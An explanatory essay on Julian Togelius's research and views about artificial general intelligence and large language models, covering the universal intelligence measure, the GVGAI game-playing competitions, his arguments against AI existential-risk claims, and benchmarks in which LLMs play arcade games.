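# Julian Togelius on what large language models can and cannot do

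## Before ChatGPT: Togelius's work and games as a test of general intelligence

Julian Togelius is a professor of computer science at New York University who studies artificial intelligence through programs that play and design games. He is publicly sceptical of the idea of artificial general intelligence and wrote an introductory book on the subject in 2024. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he had spent more than a decade working on how to test machines for general intelligence.

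ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that its developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, write code and use tools. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of mental tasks, though METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that definitions vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on economic output, so a system could meet it and still lose at every arcade game, as long as playing them has little economic value. Togelius's research instead measures how an agent copes with tasks that nobody prepared it for.

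Togelius took a first degree in philosophy at Lund in 2001 and a doctorate in computer science at Essex in 2007. According to his biographical note in *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*, which he co-wrote with Perez, Samothrakis and others, an early interest in consciousness "got him nowhere". He taught at the IT University of Copenhagen before moving to New York, where he directs the Game Innovation Lab.

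Togelius also has commercial interests that are relevant when weighing his views. He lists himself as a co-founder of modl.ai, which makes bots and testing tools for game developers, and as head of AI at Nof1, which applies AI to financial markets. According to NYU Tandon's *AI for Gaming and Beyond*, he is a principal at OriGenAI, which sells prediction software to the energy industry. He also sits on an advisory council at Unity, the game-engine company, according to NYU Tandon's *Unity Forms AI Council to Accelerate Product Innovation*. These firms sell AI for particular jobs, which gives him a stake in AI doing well and perhaps a habit of thinking about it one job at a time.

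### A formula for intelligence

Togelius's main theoretical statement on the subject is a paper he wrote with Tom Schaul and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who were then both at the Swiss institute IDSIA. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, start from a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published four years earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn the phrase into a sum:

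$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu(\pi)$$

Here π is the agent, anything that receives observations and picks actions. Each μ is an environment, which defines how a world responds to actions and when it gives reward, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could run. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter cap that total at 1 so that no single environment can dominate the result. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Because K is in a negative exponent, every extra bit halves the environment's weight. The result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

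The weights must be unequal, because equal weights over infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They use the example of an intelligence-test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. A fourth-degree polynomial fits those four numbers and continues with 58, but test-setters mark 10 as correct, which rewards the simpler rule.

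A toy case shows the formula at work. Suppose that E holds only three games, and that two players have the expected scores below.

| Game | K (bits) | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting coins | 1 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Dodging rocks | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A chess variant | 3 | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.2. The generalist isn't very good at anything, but it scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.0125, or about 0.41, which is about twice the specialist's score. With equal weights, the specialist scores higher, averaging 0.40 to the generalist's 0.37. So the preference for generalists comes partly from counting many environments and partly from the weights.

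Legg and Hutter reason the same way about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought a reward after which observation, because Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns outside chess. They argue for this ranking without calculating Υ, which nobody can do for either machine. The calculation requires finding the shortest program that describes an environment, which means trying every shorter program and discarding those that fail. Some of these programs run forever, and no general method can identify which ones, a limit known as the halting problem.

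Schaul and colleagues add their own objection that the formula ignores time. Two agents that would choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs so long to think that it never moves. In the same year, Legg and Veness (2011) were trying to make the measure usable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they describe it as computable only asymptotically, which makes a practical test hard to build.

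*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler ones more weight. Schaul and colleagues had already considered a less technical version of this objection, that a test of intelligence should not count easy tasks most. They answer that complex games far outnumber simple ones and so carry substantial weight together, and that it is fair to doubt the general intelligence of a maths genius who cannot tie his shoes. The first answer has a limit, because the weights must add up to a finite total. Beyond some length, the infinitely many remaining games together count for almost nothing.

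### From all environments to games

The 2011 paper makes three fixes before it gets to games. It replaces K with a quantity a tester can calculate: the length of the description as written, even if a shorter one exists, plus the logarithm of the environment's running time. In base 2, doubling the running time adds as much to the total as lengthening the description by one bit.

It also gives the agent a fixed budget of computing time to split between learning and evaluation. Rewards in the learning phase do not count, and the agent decides when to switch to evaluation but cannot switch back. This allows a comparison between an agent that reasons well and can skip the learning phase and one that learns by trial and error and can spend most of its budget there. The score is an average over finished games, because a sum would favour a "hyperactive" agent that plays badly but very fast.

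The last repair replaces the infinite sum with sampling. The tester draws environments at random, with simple ones more likely to be drawn, and averages the raw scores. In the toy case, the chances of drawing the three games would be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and over many draws the specialist would average about 0.23 and the generalist about 0.47. The tester can stop after any number of draws, but more draws make the estimate more accurate.

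Games are useful as tests of intelligence partly because they come with a score, so the tester doesn't have to invent a reward. Designers build them so that beginners make some progress and experts make much more, so games can measure skill at every level. They also need few resources and run fast. One version of Super Mario Bros used for research ran a couple of hundred games per second. Together, games test perception, planning, memory, navigation and the prediction of other players. Schaul and colleagues compare games with other testbeds on these criteria and rate the others lower, including theorem proving and natural language. They fault natural language for lacking simplicity, a natural reward and diversity.

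No single game is enough, however. Researchers used to argue that serious progress on chess would yield techniques for real-world problems, a claim the authors answer with "well, no". They also describe the opposite habit of deciding, once a program masters a task, that the task never needed intelligence. Using a broad sample of unseen games is meant to avoid both problems, because entrants cannot tailor a program to the games and sceptics have agreed to the test in advance.

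Restricting the environments makes the test less general, and Schaul and colleagues concede that it introduces a bias. Much of that bias comes from the game description language, the notation in which the tester writes the games. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition, an older contest built mostly on board games, and six lines in a language called Ludi. Because a game's weight depends on the length of its description, the same game can count for a great deal in one test and almost nothing in another. If the complexities of the coin game and the chess variant in the toy case are swapped, the specialist wins by 0.54 to 0.23.

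Legg and Hutter can partly defend their measure with a theorem that changing from one universal programming language to another alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits. The defence is only partial because a difference of even twenty bits would change a weight by a factor of about a million. Game description languages are too limited for the theorem to apply. Togelius and his co-authors say there is "some substance", depending on the language, to the objection that a game-based test would capture only narrow aspects of intelligence.

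### The contest

Three years later Togelius and Schaul, with Diego Perez, Spyridon Samothrakis and Simon Lucas, ran the first competition on the General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI), which researchers later used to test LLMs as well. Its games resemble arcade titles of the early 1980s, and the organisers wrote them in the Video Game Description Language. Each description lists the kinds of object in the game, what happens when two of them collide, and the conditions that end play. A separate text file lays out each level, one character per square. In a version of Space Invaders, the collision rules remove an alien and add a point when a shot hits it, and under the ending rules the player wins when no aliens remain.

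Perez and colleagues used 30 games with five levels each. Entrants could practise on ten of them. They could also submit programs to run on another ten and see the results, without being told which games these were. The last ten decided the ranking, and entrants had no access to them before the deadline.

A program received the positions of the objects, with each type identified by a number, along with the score and the available actions, but not the rules. It had 40 milliseconds to choose each move. It also had a forward model, which let it copy the current state of the game, try an action in the copy and check the outcome. A planning program could therefore try hundreds or thousands of simulated moves before each real one, without having to learn how the game worked.

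This test was looser than the one the 2011 paper had proposed. The organisers designed the games by hand instead of sampling them by length, and they ranked the entrants on each game and added up points, so every game counted equally. Objections to Occam's razor therefore do not affect the results. The organisers also distributed features across the three sets so that the final games, though new, had only kinds of features that appeared in the earlier ones.

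### What the results showed

The table gives the share of plays won by four of the eighteen programs in 2014.

| Program | Practice games | Validation games | Final test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS (winner) | 80% | 48% | 51% |
| Plain tree search | 54% | 22% | 32% |
| IdealStandard | 26% | 24% | 27% |
| Random moves | 10% | 8% | 16% |

OLETS, by Adrien Couëtoux, uses the forward model to build a tree of possible action sequences and favours branches that lead to high scores. It learns nothing from one game to the next. Overfitting, or tailoring a program to the games its author could see, may explain part of its fall from 80% to about half, but not all of it, because the organisers' sample program, a plain tree search with no game-specific knowledge, fell as well. The table has no human results, though Perez and colleagues listed human play among their plans. It therefore shows how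 far the winner's 51% was above random play, but not how far it was below human play.

IdealStandard resembles the specialist in the toy case. It finds paths to doors and useful objects, and it came first in Camel Race, a validation game about reaching a goal before the other runners. OLETS earned no points in that game. IdealStandard had the fourth-most wins on the final games but finished thirteenth, because its wins were concentrated in a few games and the points system rewarded placing well in many.

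Later editions produced broadly similar results. After three years of contests, Guerrero-Romero, Louis and Perez-Liebana (2017), in *Beyond Playing to Win*, reported that no approach had won more than 60% of plays across the game sets and that most winners stayed below 50%. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Togelius co-wrote, found that variants of the leading search methods struggled to win even a quarter of plays across the framework's hundred or so single-player games. In one experiment it describes, giving tree search up to 30 times the usual computing time improved its results only marginally, through fewer losses rather than more wins.

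The most successful entrant, YOLOBOT, won several editions by using two methods: it searched systematically when a game looked predictable and randomly sampled possible futures when chance played a part. Whether that counts as generality or as two specialists with a switch is open to argument, but the evidence leans towards the latter. When researchers made the forward model unreliable, YOLOBOT performed very badly, and the simple sample programs rose to the top of the rankings. According to a chapter in the book *General Video Game Artificial Intelligence*, all these planners lacked the ability to look at a new game and work out what winning requires.

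A separate track came closer to the 2011 proposal by removing the forward model and making programs learn by playing. It drew few entries, with only two in 2018, both from the same group. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report those entries' scores beside those of sample programs that used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. On one game, a network of this kind scored 61.5 on an unseen level that closely resembled a training level, and beat OLETS, which still had its forward model. On the game's other two unseen levels, which had the same rules but different layouts, the network scored −1 and 0.3, against 48.6 and 3.1 for OLETS.

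## 2022 to 2024: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the book on artificial general intelligence

*A very short history of some times we solved AI* (Togelius, 2020) is a mock chronicle of machines that people had taken for truly intelligent. It ends with GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early LLMs that OpenAI released before ChatGPT, which come after Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo. The entries for the two models are identical. Togelius's serious point was that GPT-3 had shown that a system can write coherent text without general intelligence. He doubted the concept of general intelligence even when applied to people, who in his view have a set of strategies for problems in a world they largely built for themselves. But he also thought it very likely that somebody could one day build a computer system with roughly a person's abilities.

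In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, Togelius explained in more detail what he thought LLMs lacked. In *We tried learning AI from games. How about learning from players?* (Togelius, 2022), he called them "incredibly capable" and noted that they could translate and answer factual questions without having been trained to, but he denied that they were agents. In his view, an agent acts in a world, and it is more intelligent the better it does across a set of environments, which is close to the idea behind the 2011 formula. He wrote that GPT-3 had only learned which words were likely to follow others, so any truth in its output was a side effect. When he asked it for biographies of himself, it mixed correct statements with inventions, such as that he taught at Sussex and had invented AlphaGo. He was not worried about a language model taking over the world, because such models "don't know how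 to do anything".

His remedy was to train large networks on recordings of people playing games. The network would predict the player's next action from the state of the game, as a language model predicts the next word. Networks that learned a game by reinforcement learning tended to fail on new levels, as they had in the GVGAI learning track. He hoped that data from many games would lead to more general abilities. Game companies had the data but guarded it. He also had a commercial interest, since modl.ai planned to use such models for playing and testing games.

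In the post, Togelius joked that training a model like GPT-3 by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the quality of its text, would finish in 2146. The joke was out of date within months. ChatGPT came out that November, and *Large Language Models and Games* (2024), a survey he co-wrote with Roberto Gallotta, Graham Todd and others, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as part of ChatGPT's training. In this method, people judge a model's answers, developers turn the judgements into a reward, and training makes well-liked answers more likely. Togelius may have meant training on reward alone, whereas ChatGPT's developers started with a network that had already learned from text. Even so, the method gives a model's writing consequences, which he had said GPT-3's lacked.

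Togelius wrote *As A Large Language Model, I* (2023) in the voice of an LLM. The narrator has learned which utterances people prefer, so its words are "both probable and likable". But it has "never been outside the library" and does not know what the words in the books mean.

### Elden Ring and the word "intelligence"

On 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release, Togelius (2022), in *The Cult of Gai*, compared people who expect a superintelligent machine to destroy humanity with a doomsday cult. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, revived that debate, and he answered on 3 April with an argument instead of a parable, in *Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?*

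Elden Ring is a 2022 fantasy game about vengeful gods and a ruined civilisation. It takes up around 50 gigabytes, and Togelius thinks nobody entirely understands how it works. It can read and write files on the player's drive, communic…es over the internet, and is full of violence. Nobody believes it will kill us all. Anyone who fears that a system distantly related to GPT-4 will do so therefore has to explain how that system differs from Elden Ring in a relevant way.

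Togelius argued that calling GPT-4 AI doesn't explain how it differs from Elden Ring, because AI is the name of a research field whose products have little in common. GPT-4, AlphaGo and the image generator Stable Diffusion share little besides gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error. He also addressed the suggestion that dangerous software would have goals, modify itself and spread. He knew of no AI system that did so in any way that Elden Ring didn't. Computer viruses had been spreading and modifying themselves since the 1980s, and few people worried much about them.

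The remaining fear is of future systems that are "intelligent", and he spends most of the post on that word. Psychologists can measure something they call intelligence in people, using batteries of mental tests whose results correlate with job performance. Outside this setting he finds the word close to meaningless. Some crows and their relatives seem to beat humans at remembering locations over long periods, and chimpanzees beat humans at some short-term memory tasks, so he sees no fair way to rank species. In the 1950s people called symbol manipulation intelligence and worried about machines that could do it, as Excel now does. He imagines the smartest person you know thinking ten times faster, with ten times the long-term memory. That person would ace an IQ test and probably program very well, but he sees no route from there to ruling the world.

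His diagnosis is that the argument for danger uses one word for two properties. It runs roughly like this, with examples added:

1. A system has property A, such as writing good code.
2. Anything with property B, such as the ability to improve itself without limit, could endanger humanity.
3. Both A and B are "intelligence", so the system could endanger humanity.

The conclusion doesn't follow unless somebody shows that A leads to B. Togelius asks those who make the argument to drop the word and specify which systems can improve themselves, how, and by how much. He grants that a developer could set up an LLM to train on its own output, but thinks it very unclear how much the LLM would improve. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023) recommended the post and his thread about it as an excellent account of why such "doomerism" is "ill-conceived".

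He is right about arguments that depend on the word. But he goes too far when he asks for a case that refers only to "concrete capabilities observed in actual software", because this would rule out any warning about a technology before somebody builds it. The tenfold person is also a poor comparison for a program, whose owner could run thousands of copies at once.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that GPT-4 and Elden Ring may both have access to a disk and a network, but GPT-4 can do far more different things with that access. The game does only what its programmers wrote it to do. GPT-4 could write a new program on request, and the program could be run once somebody connected the model to software that executes its code. On 23 March, eleven days before the post, OpenAI had announced plugins that let ChatGPT call outside services. The range of things GPT-4 can do also counts against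 his 2022 remark that language models don't know how to do anything.

Togelius begins to reply in his 2024 book. Amore (2025), in *Julian Togelius, Artificial General Intelligence*, a review for a philosophy journal, quotes his answer to the scenario in the Terminator films: "building agentic systems is a choice". Disaster would also require someone to give an uncontrollable system the nuclear launch sequence. With plugins, however, developers had already begun to build agentic systems, and a program that can write code might break into a system without being given access.

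Togelius returned to the word "intelligence" in August 2023, in a post that compares it with other quantities. Mass has a simple definition and no upper limit. With funniness, people broadly agree that some jokes are funnier than others, but it is hard to imagine a joke that scores 100 on a scale where the best one you have heard scores 10. Togelius admitted to being confused, but thought it very questionable that intelligence is an unbounded number that applies to any organism or machine. He also called technical definitions such as universal intelligence "hopelessly far" from normal usage. These views are in tension with his own work from 2011, when he tried to make universal intelligence a practical measure, since it applies to any agent. He could still answer that an agent could score high without having the skills for a takeover.

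By November he was arguing that effective AI safety regulation would mean surveillance of what people compute at home, because researchers can reach the same capability by many methods and AI runs on ordinary computers. He wanted governments to regulate products, such as credit scoring, and to ban attempts to regulate large models. His argument is weakest in assuming that home computers are enough. In May 2022 he had himself attributed the progress of language models to scale, and that of image generators largely to "slightly obscene amounts of data and compute". He answers that methods change, and that people could spread the training over many personal machines.

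### "Sparks" of AGI

Researchers at Microsoft drew a very different lesson from GPT-4, which they described in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* in March 2023. According to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), they found that the model could solve "novel and difficult tasks" in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields. They thought it could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* quotes this description and calls it quite reasonable under a sufficiently undemanding definition of AGI.

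Togelius's April post does not mention the paper. The paper's claim rests on breadth, which the 2011 formula rewards, so he could not easily have called the evidence irrelevant. The strength of that evidence depends on how new the tasks were to GPT-4. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* compares several definitions of AGI and finds that all of them, explicitly or not, include solving problems that were not in the training data. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not directly check whether it included the tasks. The Microsoft team also chose its own tasks, whereas the 2011 proposal was to draw them at random.

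### The book

MIT Press published *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) on 24 September 2024, in a series for general readers. In *Artificial General Intelligence (the book) is here!*, Togelius (2024) recalled starting the book about two years earlier, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 both arrived while he was writing. One of the book's main points is that AGI is "a confused and confusing idea", because we don't know what either intelligence or generality means.

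Togelius begins with programs that do one thing extremely well. The Logic Theorist of 1956 proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best human players of chess and Go. By his account, some AI systems have been superhuman in some sense for more than half a century. These systems are also narrow. According to the distributor's description of *Artificial General Intelligence*, the world's best chess program can't play Tetris, but "some very recent AI systems", presumably LLMs, are generalists to a degree.

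Togelius tries definitions from other fields to work out what a fully general system would be. In psychology, the leading account is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which describes about ten broad abilities that all correlate with a common factor, *g*. Amore reports that Togelius finds it too narrow because it leaves out managing one's own body and relations with other people. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences covers more but lacks scientific rigour. Ethology, the study of animal behaviour, suggests that human intelligence looks general only to humans and is an "idiosyncratic set of cognitive abilities" that evolved for a particular niche. A definition from computer science is the capacity to solve all possible problems, which nobody can test. Definitions based on learning to solve problems are easier to test, but the tests usually measure something too narrow.

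He ends up defining AGI systems, for the purposes of the book, as "significantly more generally capable" than anything called AI today. This relative definition lets him discuss the subject without settling what intelligence is, but whether a system counts as AGI then depends on what date "today" refers to. If "today" keeps moving, no system can qualify while it is current. If it means September 2024, later models could qualify while still failing at many things people do easily.

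The book describes two main routes to such systems. One is self-supervised learning, in which the data supply their own answers, so nobody has to label them by hand. For text, a training program hides the next word of a passage and has the network predict it. Developers use this method to build foundation models such as LLMs, large networks that they can adapt to many uses. Togelius says LLMs can do many tasks because people can rephrase those tasks as completing a text. Amore lists the drawbacks Togelius names: bias from the training text, unreliability, and little capacity for reasoning or mathematics. Later models have overturned the judgement on mathematics. One remedy Togelius considers is to train models to use other software for the jobs they do badly, which would also make them less like Elden Ring.

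The other route is open-ended learning, in which one program generates problems in virtual worlds, other programs learn to solve them, and the problems get harder as the solvers improve. In a research statement of July 2022, Togelius had sketched such a world, where agents would learn by gradient descent during their lifetimes and evolve across generations, and human players could join in to pose or solve problems. He thought that tasks and environments were holding agents back far more than learning algorithms were. The book gives LLMs a place on one of the two routes it presents as most promising, and Togelius had been working on the other for almost twenty years.

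Amore calls the book an excellent introduction and admires how Togelius shows that the problem is sometimes the way people frame a question. But the review is mostly summary, and Amore does not challenge what the book says about LLMs or danger.

Two days after publication, Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, criticized definitions based on economically valuable work, such as OpenAI's. He argued that once machines do a job, it becomes less valuable and people invent new work, as they did when most of them left farming. It seemed "preposterous" to him that a technology could beat us at whatever work we came up with in response to it. He also imagined taking an LLM, a computer and a big battery back in time. The LLM could not milk cows or harvest wheat, and the economy of the distant past could support only a few advisers. This example shows that the definition depends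 on the time and place. The argument from history is weaker, because the machines that displaced farm workers could not learn the new jobs. A system that learned new work as fast as people do would take those jobs too, and whether anyone can build one is the point in dispute.

### Language models in his own research

Togelius still worked with LLMs. Gallotta and colleagues say LLMs have remarkable potential in a broad range of applications, including games, and describe GPT-2, one of the targets of the 2020 joke, as the model that made text prediction more than a niche pursuit. Togelius also expected generative AI to give games endless open worlds and autonomous characters. In NYU Tandon's *'Video games are in for quite a trip'*, he said games "are just going to get so much better".

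By then his group had tested LLMs on a task far from ordinary text. *Level Generation Through Large Language Models* (Todd, Earle and colleagues, 2023) used them to make levels for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a crate, so a crate pushed into a corner stays there, and a level that looks fine can be impossible to solve. A model that writes a level row by row also has to keep track of vertically adjacent squares, which are a whole row apart in the text.

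Todd and colleagues found that LLMs could produce working Sokoban levels, which a text predictor might well have been unable to do, and that their performance rose dramatically with the number of levels in the training set. This dependence on data suggests that the models got much of their skill from the Sokoban examples and less from what they had already learned from text. Large sets of levels are hard to find for most games, and none exist for a newly invented one.

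## 2025 and early 2026: the argument that language models fail at unfamiliar games

After using LLMs to write Sokoban levels, Togelius's group tested whether LLMs could play such games. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper with Togelius among its six authors, adapts GVGAI, the framework behind the 2014 competition. The benchmark tests a version of a claim Togelius had made three years earlier, that language models don't know how to do anything.

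### Arcade games as text

The framework already stored its rules and levels as text, which made the conversion fairly simple. A program translates each rule into an English sentence, for instance that when the avatar (the player's character) touches a key, the key disappears and the avatar has it. The screen becomes a grid of symbols, with a list of what they stand for. In one example, "a" is the avatar, "b" a wall, "%" a diamond and "$" an enemy. Because a model may misread the grid, the prompt also gives positions in words and numbers, such as a diamond at row 2, column 7. It then lists the available actions and gives some advice on strategy. The model replies with the number of an action, the game carries it out, and the cycle repeats.

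Each move used about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, used about 8,000. The models had no simulator, could not run code and received no record of earlier moves. A model that had just walked into a wall would therefore get the same prompt again, with no sign that the move had failed. Li and colleagues tried adding up to 20,000 tokens of history, but this raised costs without improving win rates in most games.

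Besides wins, they counted "meaningful" steps, which changed the score or visibly changed the game world. Doing nothing, repeating an ineffective move and stepping back and forth did not count. Step efficiency is 1 minus the ratio of the average number of steps in a win to the maximum allowed, so a player that averages 200 steps per win with a limit of 1,000 gets 0.8. The overall score is an equally weighted average of the share of meaningful steps, the number of steps (fewer is better), the reward and the win rate.

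That average can mislead. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, got an overall score of 0.45 on a game called Brainman without winning a level, but only 0.35 on Surround, where it won every level. The win rate is the better guide. GPT-4o-mini played all 118 games, once per level, and won about 10% of the time. About half its steps were meaningful.

### Six models on six games

A second experiment compared six LLMs on six games, with five levels per game and five plays per level. The table shows the percentage of plays won, and the last column gives the plain average. The last three rows are for programs that are not language models. OLETS (the 2014 winner) and the plain tree search both use the forward model to plan ahead, and PPO is a network trained by reinforcement learning.

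| Player | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Realsokoban | Sokoban | Zelda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 52 | 72 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 50 | 29 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 0 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 8 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 17 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
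| OLETS | 100 | 56 | 68 | 0 | 24 | 76 | 54 |
| Plain tree search | 100 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| PPO | 64 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |

Li and colleagues conclude that LLMs generally do worse than search. This is true of five of the six LLMs, but o3-mini, which had no forward model, beat the plain tree search on average. It also won about twice as often as OLETS on Sokoban.

The differences between LLMs matter at least as much as the gap to the search programs. The two that ran as reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came first and second. DeepSeek's two models are easier to compare because they share a base network, and the reasoning version won about twice as often. Gemini 2.5 Pro can also reason, but Li and colleagues ran it with that ability turned off. In *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, NYU's engineering school quotes Togelius's verdict on LLMs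 and the updated benchmark: "They absolutely suck. All of them." That is hard to reconcile with o3-mini's scores of 80% on Aliens and 72% on Zelda, although the table has no human scores for comparison.

These games were not really unfamiliar either. Aliens is a version of Space Invaders, and Sokoban and Boulder Dash are decades old. The models could also read the rules in the prompt. Their failures are therefore stronger evidence of a weakness than failures at new games would be, while their wins show less about how they would handle an unfamiliar game.

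### How the models went wrong

Many errors were spatial. Models confused up with down, or rows with columns, and mistook distant objects on the same line for neighbours. Some repeatedly walked into a wall between them and a key. With the coordinates listed, GPT-4o-mini's win rate rose from 0 to 8% on Aliens and from 0 to 4% on Escape, but neither change was statistically significant over 25 plays.

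Models also made errors when objects changed. When the avatar picks up a key, the framework replaces its symbol with one for an avatar with a key. Gemini sometimes responded as if the avatar had vanished, while o3-mini handled the same information correctly. Models also often left the avatar standing next to a key or switch, perhaps because they assumed being near it was enough.

Some of the failures may be due to the prompts. Li and colleagues print an example that tells the model to avoid "enemies (gems)", although the same prompt lists enemies and diamonds as different things. The objects in the prompt match those of Boulderdash, a game about collecting diamonds. No LLM won a single play of that game, while the search programs, which don't read the advice, won up to 56% of plays.

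Win rates also don't distinguish between a player that loses because it misjudges what a move will do and one that predicts the result correctly but still chooses badly. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tests prediction separately by checking whether LLMs correctly work out a game's next states from its rules. It also cites earlier work that found LLMs weak over long stretches of play and very sensitive to prompt design. That sensitivity is a reason for caution with any single score, including those in the table.

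### The wider argument

In February 2026 Togelius used the *Computational Intelligence and Games* list on Google Groups to announce *What can we learn about AGI from game AI?*, a position paper he wrote with Graham Todd, Sam Earle and Georgios Yannakakis. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* and Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* presumably describe the same paper. The paper reviews the main ways of building game-playing programs and argues that none of them can handle a game it wasn't prepared for.

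The argument begins with reinforcement learning. A network can become superhuman at a game by playing it millions of times, but changing the colours or the positions on the screen can ruin its play. The GVGAI learning track had shown a similar weakness years earlier. The Deep Q-Network's learning method was general enough to learn 49 Atari games without game-specific engineering, as Google DeepMind (2026) recalls. However, the researchers trained a separate network for each game, and none of those networks could play the other 48.

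Planning programs generalise better because they don't depend on earlier training. But they need a simulator that is accurate and much faster than the game itself, and neither most modern video games nor the real world comes with one. OLETS relied on GVGAI's forward model, so its 54% result doesn't measure how well it would play a commercial game.

The paper predicts "almost certain failure" for LLMs on a game they have not seen, because they learn mostly from text and see few sequences of game states and actions. When LLMs succeed, they usually do so at a well-known game and with a scaffold, which is software that describes the situation to the model, keeps notes for it and carries out its actions. Performance drops sharply without a scaffold, according to NYU.

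The best-known success of the time fits this description. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a long role-playing game from the 1990s. AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* (2026) notes that the model was far slower than a person, repeated bizarre mistakes and relied on a custom scaffold. Walkthroughs of Pokémon Blue are also widely available online, so the run is poor evidence for or against the ability to play unfamiliar games. It does show how much the surrounding software matters, since the same model, with no notes and its reasoning turned off, won only 15% of plays in the GVGAI test.

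"Almost certain failure" is still too strong for some new games. *Measuring General Intelligence* (2025) generated new games and had LLMs play against opponents trained on each one by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won between 7.5% and 9% of the time, but the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 won between 31% and 36%. The LLMs had only a description of each game, so winning a third of the time against specialists is a respectable result. However, these turn-based games are much simpler than most commercial video games, and even the reasoning models struggled to plan over several turns.

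### Learning time

The paper also compares how long people and machines take to learn. Popular Science reports the paper's example of a program that learns by curiosity-based reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching situations it could not predict. Such a program may need four million actions to finish a game, which takes about 37 hours at 30 actions a second. A person usually works out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours.

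The gap in time is a factor of about four, which is surprisingly small for an argument that machines are far behind. According to NYU's account of the paper, a skilled person can learn a game in "perhaps tens of hours", a range that includes 37 hours.

The gap looks larger when counted in decisions. Someone who presses three keys a second for ten hours makes 108,000 key presses, about a thirty-seventh of the program's total. People can also reuse what they learn. After finishing one platform game, they know roughly what spikes and ladders do in the next, whereas a network of this kind usually has to start again. They also bring years of experience with physical objects, which the paper treats as their main advantage. An LLM has also learned a great deal beforehand, though mostly from text.

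### Coding as a game

An obvious objection is that LLMs have become very good at programming, which is also hard. In an interview published by the magazine IEEE Spectrum on 29 March 2026, Togelius was asked how models could be bad at playing games yet improve so fast at writing the code for them. He first said, "It's super weird." In *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*, Smith summarises his explanation as being that coding is a "well-behaved game".

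Suppose someone gives a model ten tests and asks it for a function that converts dates from one format to another. The goal is explicit, because the function is finished when it passes the tests. Feedback takes seconds, and a failed test shows which date went wrong and what the function returned. The model has also trained on an enormous amount of code, much of which does similar jobs.

Now suppose the model starts a new adventure game and dies in a swamp after an hour. It may not have been told what the goal is. In Red Dead Redemption, an open-world western that Popular Science uses as an example, each mission has a clear end, but winning the whole game is much less clearly defined. The death is feedback, but it doesn't show whether the mistake was entering the swamp or leaving a rope behind forty minutes earlier. The training data also contain no examples of anyone playing the new game.

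This is a good explanation of why coding came first. It is weaker evidence that LLMs cannot learn to play games, since it attributes their failure to missing training and poor feedback, and developers can supply more training and better feedback. Togelius himself proposed training on recordings of play in 2022. NYU describes a stronger conclusion, that closing the gap would probably take new architectures and new ways of learning, because current LLMs have no means of building up knowledge over many hours of play. Notes kept in a scaffold are a partial substitute, but how much they can help has to be tested on games and can't be settled by the comparison with coding.

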